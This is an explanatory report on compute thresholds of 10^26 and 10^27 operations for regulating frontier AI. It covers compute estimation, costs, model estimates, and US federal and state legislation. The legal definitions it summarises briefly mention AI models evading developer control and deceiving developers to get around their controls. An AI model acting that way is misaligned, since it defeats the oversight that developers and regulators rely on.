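# Compute thresholds of 10^26 and 10^27 operations for regulating future frontier AI

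## What a training-compute threshold measures

To train an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Every adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Each of these arithmetic steps is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

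Lawmakers began to adopt such thresholds in 2023. In October of that year, the American Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). No deployed model was known to have used that much at the time. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, and presumes that a general-purpose model above that level, meaning a model that can perform many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk". *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, puts the first crossing of 10^26 at February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. A threshold of 10^27 would be ten times higher. Whether a law should start that high, so that it reaches only future models that might cause catastrophic harm, depends partly on what training at these levels requires in machines,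 data and money.

### Total operations and operations per second

Manufacturers rate chips by speed, in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with total FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26. Developers reach that total by using many thousands of chips at once. A threshold on total FLOP treats a large cluster that runs for a month the same as a smaller one that runs for a year, if both perform the same number of operations.

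The executive order also set a threshold for computing capacity per second. Anyone who possessed a cluster above that threshold had to report it, whether or not anyone had trained a large model on it. The thresholds of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 all refer to total operations.

Heim and Koessler point out that there is no standard method for measuring total training compute. Under the conventions in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, a combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations, and an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on more precise 32-bit numbers.

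### The estimate from parameters and data

For most language models a short formula gives the total closely enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

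Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because Meta published the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure the paper gives for the run.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, and both Epoch AI and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, count only those active parameters when estimating training compute. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, therefore has the same training compute as a 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. This makes total parameter count a poor guide to whether a model exceeds a threshold.

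The formula can also be used to estimate model size and training data from a compute threshold, given a ratio of data to parameters. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists at 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. With D equal to 20 × N, compute is 120 × N², so 10^26 corresponds to a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens. Raising the threshold to 10^27 multiplies each by the square root of ten, to about 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens.

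Developers often depart from this ratio. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 38 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio 10^26 operations would train a model with about 0.66 trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. Developers use much higher ratios for smaller models, because these are cheaper to run and extra training data improves them. *UberWeb* lists Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, at 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. Training Qwen3-8B took only 1.7 × 10^24 operations.

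### Chips, days and dollars

Converting operations into hardware requires an assumption about how fast chips run in practice. Chips run below their rated speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% of rated speed as typical for large runs. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s, the successor to the A100, and each achieved 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, or 38–43% of its rated speed. The table below assumes 400 trillion operations per second per chip.

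| | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter | 0.9 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 58 trillion |
| H100-hours | 69 million | 694 million |
| Days on 100,000 H100s | 29 | 289 |
| Rental cost at $1.80 per H100-hour | $125 million | $1.25 billion |
| Rental cost at $3 per H100-hour | $208 million | $2.1 billion |

Heim and Koessler assumed the lower price in 2024 and called it optimistic. The higher price is near the market rate of August 2026. Figures from the data firm Silicon Data, reported by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, show H100 rentals rising from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3. Neither price covers staff or the experiments that precede a large run.

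Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost only $70 million. At their hourly price, that buys about 39 million chip-hours, so each H100 would have to sustain about 710 trillion operations per second, more than 70% of its maximum. Meta did not come close to that rate, so the figures in the table are probably more reliable for this chip.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s is no longer exceptional. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If its operator gave the whole site to one run and kept every chip at the working speed above, 10^26 would take two days and 10^27 about nineteen. These times are optimistic, since coordination gets harder as clusters grow. On 100,000 H100s, 10^27 would take nine and a half months, slightly longer than the roughly nine months beyond which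 Epoch AI judges a run uneconomic. Any developer that can rent a large cluster for a month therefore has the hardware to reach 10^26, while 10^27 requires either a much larger site or a run too long to make commercial sense.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

All of these conversions describe pre-training, the first and largest training run, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then use post-training to make the model follow instructions and to improve particular skills such as coding, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

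Post-training can change a model a great deal with little compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning, one form of post-training, usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and that the largest known case took about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They also cite research in which post-training enhancements improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. These figures date from 2024 and may understate how much compute developers now use for post-training. A recital to the EU's AI Act suggests counting post-training compute toward a threshold, while Heim and Koessler would leave it out.

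A threshold on training compute does not count inference, which is the use of the finished model. Inference needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, so Llama 3.1 405B performs about 810 billion operations for each token it processes. Processing about 47 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training the model did.

### From compute to risk

A count of arithmetic operations matters to a regulator only because it correlates with something more important. The evidence for this correlation begins with scaling laws, regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes. As training compute grows, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve. The gains diminish, since each further reduction of the same proportion requires multiplying the compute again.

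Meta, for example, used these regularities to choose the size of a Llama 3 model. The Llama Team trained small models of various sizes on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and found which size gave the lowest loss at each budget. They then extended the pattern to a budget almost four thousand times that of their largest experiment. It predicted that the best size would be 402 billion parameters, and they built a model with 405 billion. The exact size mattered little, because at large budgets the loss barely changes when a developer trades some parameters for more data.

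Predicting text well is not the same as being able to do something useful or dangerous. To connect the two, the team related compute to a model's loss on the correct answers to a test called the ARC Challenge, and then related that loss to the share of questions answered correctly. Their forecast only slightly underestimated the finished model's score. This is strong evidence that compute and capability are linked, though it comes from one test and one developer's models.

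The link is looser outside such conditions. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least over part of the range, and that abilities sometimes seem to jump while loss falls gradually. Some of the jumps may come from the scoring, since a test that accepts only the exact answer hides partial progress. Training data also affects performance. When the Llama Team finished training their 8-billion-parameter model on a small amount of high-quality mathematics, its score on a set of school-level problems rose by 24%, but the same method barely changed the 405-billion-parameter model's score. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, even though it had more pre-training data than any earlier model.

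These findings are compatible because compute predicts capability well when the rest of the training stays the same, and less well when methods differ. A legal threshold has to apply one number to every developer over several years of changing methods, so it relies on the weaker relationship.

Capability, in turn, is only part of risk. A model that can help find flaws in software is more dangerous where many people want to attack and few can defend, and less dangerous where defenders use it first. Heim and Koessler list other factors that affect risk, including the number and skill of malicious actors, the balance between attack and defence, and the ability of institutions to cope with an emergency. A count of operations measures none of these. They conclude that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute is imperfectly correlated with loss, loss with capability, and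 capability with risk. They still defend it as an easy initial filter that selects models for closer examination without deciding which safeguards they need.

### Where known models stand

The table below places well-known models and the thresholds on one logarithmic scale. A difference of 1 in the third column means ten times as much compute, and a difference of 0.3 means twice as much.

| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Power of ten | Basis |
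|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 23.5 | Published size and data |
| **Threshold** | **10^25** | **25.0** | EU AI Act |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.3 | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 25.6 | Developer's figure |
| **Threshold** | **10^26** | **26.0** | Executive Order 14110 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 26.2 | Outside estimate, speculative |
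| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 26.7 | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 26.7 | Outside estimate |
| **Threshold** | **10^27** | **27.0** | Ten times the order's level |

All the outside estimates come from Epoch AI. Most developers of leading models no longer publish the inputs to the formula, so the institute estimates compute from what it can find about chips and training time, or infers it from test scores. When it checked the test-score method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its documentation, Epoch AI allows for errors of up to 31-fold in either direction for estimates it labels speculative. It gives GPT-4 as an example there, but puts the same estimate in a middle category in its mid-2025 list of large models.

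This matters more the closer a model is to the threshold. Grok 3 would remain above 10^26 even if its true figure were a third of the estimate. Claude Opus 4 could be on either side, since the notes to Epoch AI's list give a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Occasionally a developer settles the question. Anthropic said that its earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). That cost is consistent with the table above.

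In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about half of 10^27 operations. Developers have released more capable models since, but the record omits runs whose compute nobody outside the company can estimate. The published figures therefore put 10^27 only a factor of two above the frontier at that date, and an unrecorded run could already have passed it.

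## How 10^26 entered American law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave legal force to a threshold of 10^26 operations that a group of academic and industry researchers had proposed earlier that year. At the time, the most compute-intensive model in Epoch AI's estimates was GPT-4, at about a fifth of that threshold. State legislators and members of Congress have since reused the number in laws and bills that attach very different duties to it.

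### The executive order of 2023

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. It concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Companies developing or planning to develop such a model had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

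Section 4.2 left it to the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update that decision regularly. Until the Secretary did so, these interim thresholds applied:

- for any model, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training;
- for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, more than 10^23 operations;
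- for a cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

Counting integer operations closes a possible loophole, since chips can do part of a neural network's arithmetic with integers. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one because specialised biological models need far less compute than chatbots but might still help someone design a pathogen. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips at their rated speed, so a company that had to report its cluster could train a reportable model on it in about a month.

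The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26, which is about five times GPT-4's estimated compute. It required reports on "ongoing or planned" training and covered companies that had only shown an intent to build a qualifying model. The order's text and date suggest that the drafters wanted early notice of the next generation of models and were content to leave existing ones out. They could also have simply adopted a round number that experts had already suggested.

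The duties were also light. Companies had to supply information, but they did not need an outside audit or permission to train or release a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the 10^26 threshold, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Every model known to be on the market while the order was in force was below the threshold, although companies may have reported larger training runs that were still in progress. Grok 3, the first released model known to exceed the threshold, came out in February 2025.

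### Two attempts at stronger controls

California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill in August 2024. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. From 2026, it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The attorney general could have sued to enforce this.

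The cost test could have changed which models the bill covered. At the rental prices given earlier, any model that passed the compute threshold would also have passed the cost test. But if Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million were right, the bill would have applied only to models trained with at least about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A fixed dollar threshold raises the effective compute threshold whenever computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 would also have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027.

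Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting among other things that it selected models by cost and size.

The Commerce Department used the number once more before Biden left office, in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule issued in January 2025 and aimed mainly at advanced chips. The rule also controlled the weights (parameters) of models at the 10^26 level, since anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

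### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a successor bill, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the earlier bill's cost test, compulsory audit and ban on risky releases. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as structured transparency, intended to build evidence for later regulation. The law took effect in January 2026.

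SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and, contrary to Heim and Koessler's advice, any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

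The law's purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the text of SB 53, defines in some detail. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its use, will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

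- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information already public in similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Fifty deaths is far short of human extinction, so the law does not depend on any view about existential risk. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition also leaves out damage that accumulates through many small events, such as widespread fraud or hiring discrimination.

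Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must also summarize for the state its assessments of risks from models it uses internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law also protects whistleblowers who disclose dangers from catastrophic risk to regulators or their employers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no official can use SB 53 to stop a release.

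California can change the threshold only by passing a new statute. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The department may recommend raising or lowering the threshold.

*California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, reproduces the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need additional legislation. This is much better evidence of intent than anything in the executive order, because it shows that lawmakers knowingly excluded weaker models. The same threshold had covered no known deployed model in October 2023, but by September 2025 it covered some of the leading models on sale, including Grok 4.

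### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version followed SB 1047 more closely. Its threshold combined 10^26 operations with a $100 million compute cost, and it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in early 2026. The amendments removed the prohibition on release and brought the act close to SB 53, with 10^26 operations as the compute threshold and $500 million in annual revenue as the test for the heavier duties. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

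Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their frontier-AI safeguards, starting in 2028. These audits let outsiders check what a company has published about itself, a task California's law leaves largely to the company and its whistleblowers.

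These laws resemble each other partly by design. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in the negotiations in Illinois, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that if enough states pass matching laws, they create a national standard before Congress acts. A developer that already complies with one state's definition has good reason to ask the next state to copy it. This incentive is probably a better explanation for the survival of 10^26 than each legislature deciding afresh that the number was still right.

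Utah nearly joined them with HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. It set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a safety plan and, for widely used chatbots that minors could reach, a child protection plan. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in that chamber. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to bring it back in the coming session.

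That letter was part of a wider federal effort against state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, as EPIC argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override state laws, and the federal bills of 2026 would do so to varying degrees.

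### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, under which federal reviews of new frontier models are voluntary (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would have created binding duties, with the main ones applying to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In return, it would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Fiefia, one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against this clause,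 later objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. On 23 July, they introduced the one with the rules for frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) prints the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure, 10^26. As in California, the count includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

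The bill sorts developers above the threshold into tiers by revenue and spending, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Financial test, over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
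| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed outside organisation to assess its safeguards continuously |

The spending test addresses a weakness of SB 53. A company can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it earns $500 million a year, and until then it would have only the lighter duties in California. The FRONTIER Act would move such a company into the middle tier once it had earned a little over $50 million in three years. Some of the gap would remain, because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests. A laboratory with no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. A developer could also train several models with 10^26 operations each, at about $200 million per run, before its spending reached $1 billion.

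The bill's reporting rules are stricter than California's. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act counts any unauthorised access to the weights and any loss of control over the model. It also counts deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bill keeps California's figures of more than 50 people or $1 billion in its definition of catastrophic risk, but adds help with cyber weapons to the list of dangers.

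### Audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act includes two kinds of outside scrutiny. The yearly audit for large developers checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Licensed organisations would examine very large developers and judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The standard is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This gives the assessor a lot of discretion, and a quite dangerous model could meet the standard if its expected benefits were very large.

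The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary found that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law in force gives officials a comparable power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, but the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. An order would normally also apply to modified versions of the model.

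The Secretary could use this power against a developer of any size, but only over a model above 10^26 operations. It would not apply to a model below that threshold, even if tests showed that the model could help someone release a pathogen. The bill's compute threshold therefore limits what the government can do in an emergency, as well as selecting which companies must publish documents.

A similar limit appears in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would prohibit companies from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. This restriction is the more demanding of the two because it applies before release and requires no finding of imminent danger.

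### A threshold that officials could only raise

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could change the compute threshold and the financial tests by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. The Under Secretary would also have to take account of changes in costs, hardware and algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a given level of performance requires less training compute.

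However, the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous level of capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. If smaller models turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to legislate again. The design makes sense if the main worry is that a fixed number will eventually cover ordinary models and small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, expressed that worry in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), where he praised the bill for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

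As introduced, section 9 of the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. But a state that extended frontier-safety duties to models below 10^26 would risk having a court strike the law down, and federal officials would have no power to cover those models either.

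### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

As of September, the House had referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees and taken no further action (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte told a conference that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December on a combined package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. It would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, a broader power than suspending a model in an emergency. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that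 she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Industry groups still want a single national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state requirements burden small businesses most. That argument is weaker for laws with a 10^26 threshold, since a company that can afford a training run that large is rarely small, and the heavier duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue. It is stronger for the many other state AI laws that have no compute threshold.

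Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The bill will also compete with proposals that use other criteria for regulation. For example, Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold renewable federal charters, and companies valued at $1 billion or more would need congressional approval.

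The executive order, SB 1047, the export rule, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Utah's HB 286, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act all set their general compute threshold at 10^26 operations, and none of the triggers described above uses 10^27. As introduced, though, the FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary to raise its threshold to 10^27 by regulation.

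## The case for a threshold above every deployed system

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations three months before Executive Order 14110, but only as an example in an appendix. The paper called on governments to set safety standards for "frontier AI", which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power and evading human control. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

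The definition includes the word "could" because the authors wanted developers to assess risks before training and before release, when nobody yet knows what a model can do. The rules therefore had to cover models that might be dangerous as well as those that are. The authors thought no model deployed in mid-2023 had such capabilities, but it would be prudent to assume the next generation might. One option was therefore to treat any general-purpose model trained with more than, say, 10^26 operations as potentially dangerous. They also suggested exempting all models below that level, so that small and academic developers could be sure the rules did not apply to them. They estimated that reaching the threshold would cost close to $100 million or more in computing alone.

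Some authors preferred instead to define frontier development as any attempt to push general capabilities beyond what exists. A regulator could apply this definition to models that use more training compute than deployed systems, without first judging whether a model is likely to be dangerous. In July 2023 both definitions led to 10^26, because that figure exceeded the training compute of every known model. The two definitions no longer lead to the same threshold, and the choice between them largely determines whether it should rise to 10^27.

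### Why regulate before anyone knows the danger

The argument begins with the sudden jumps in ability that researchers have seen as models grow, even while loss falls smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the development of GPT-3. Early models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

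Critics reply that many such jumps in capability come from all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues answer that the all-or-nothing outcome often matters most, since a self-driving car either crashes or does not. A smoother measure might have predicted the jump, but it is hard to know beforehand which measure to use.

Testing can also miss a capability. A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can check them all, and users keep finding new abilities after release. Asking a model to reason step by step, or giving it a calculator and a search engine, can improve its performance without changing the model. However, most of the sudden jumps in ability researchers have recorded are in harmless skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian. These jumps are good evidence that developers cannot fully foresee what a larger model will do, but much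 weaker evidence that a dangerous ability will arrive suddenly.

Unforeseen abilities matter more because a developer often cannot withdraw a model once someone discovers them. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, and thieves can steal a closed one even before release. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week of the model's announcement in February 2023, users had posted them on several websites. Running a model also costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. For this reason Anderljung and colleagues would regulate the development only of models that could cause harms too serious to remedy afterwards. Compensation would be of little use after an epidemic, for example, though a court can order it for someone defamed by a company's chatbot.

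All this favours rules that apply before release, and preferably before training, so the regulator needs a trigger it can check in advance. Capability tests are unsuitable because they need a model to test. Compute is easier to check, since developers plan large runs carefully and know roughly how many operations each will take. Heim and Koessler add that the company renting out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the training data or the model's design.

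*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, makes the same point about timing. It says that thresholds would ideally apply to capabilities, but that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can measure what it can do. Yet MIRI's draft agreement proposes a threshold of 10^24 operations, far below the compute used to train models that companies have already deployed. Unpredictable capabilities and irreversible harm are reasons to have a compute threshold, but they do not show that it should be high.

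### Why set the threshold high

The main reason to exempt weaker models is that people have already used and tested many of them. If careful testing finds no dangerous capabilities in one model, a model that should perform worse is unlikely to have them either. State Senator Scott Wiener relied on this reasoning when he defended SB 1047 against two investment firms that had called its threshold arbitrary. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that 10^26 was a clear way to exclude many models that, on current evidence, "lack the ability to cause critical harm". No publicly released model had reached that level in July 2024, and he said the existing ones had been tested for highly hazardous capabilities.

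This inference depends on ranking models correctly by risk. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model that uses less compute and data than another can still be riskier if its developer had a more efficient algorithm or a better dataset. The safety record of older models is therefore weak evidence about a new model of the same size built with better methods.

A high threshold also confines the burden to companies that can afford it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes AI institutions modelled partly on those for nuclear energy, and expects regulators to be able to concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. Each would carry out a frontier training run only once or twice a year, and compliance would add a small fraction to the cost. Lower thresholds cover many more models. Pistillo and colleagues counted more than 200 models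 above 10^23 operations when they wrote, compared with two in 2017. A low threshold would also burden regulators, who would have to check the reports from all those models' developers.

However, a cheap model could still be dangerous. If one turned out to be able to help someone make a pathogen, few people would exempt it from regulation because its developer might struggle to pay for compliance. The argument from cost therefore holds only if the argument from testing does.

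Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter duties warrant a higher threshold, all else being equal. Any compute threshold will cover some harmless models, and covering them burdens developers more when the duties are heavy. This principle fits SB 1047, whose duties were heavy. It is harder to reconcile with the first two thresholds in force, because the stricter rules have the lower threshold. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models and mitigate risks from 10^25 operations, while the US executive order required only information from them and started at 10^26.

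### The threshold as an initial filter

In Heim and Koessler's scheme, crossing the threshold should mainly alert the regulator to the model and require the developer to study its risks. A few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, may apply immediately. Tests then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and the developer can drop the initial precautions if the model proves safe.

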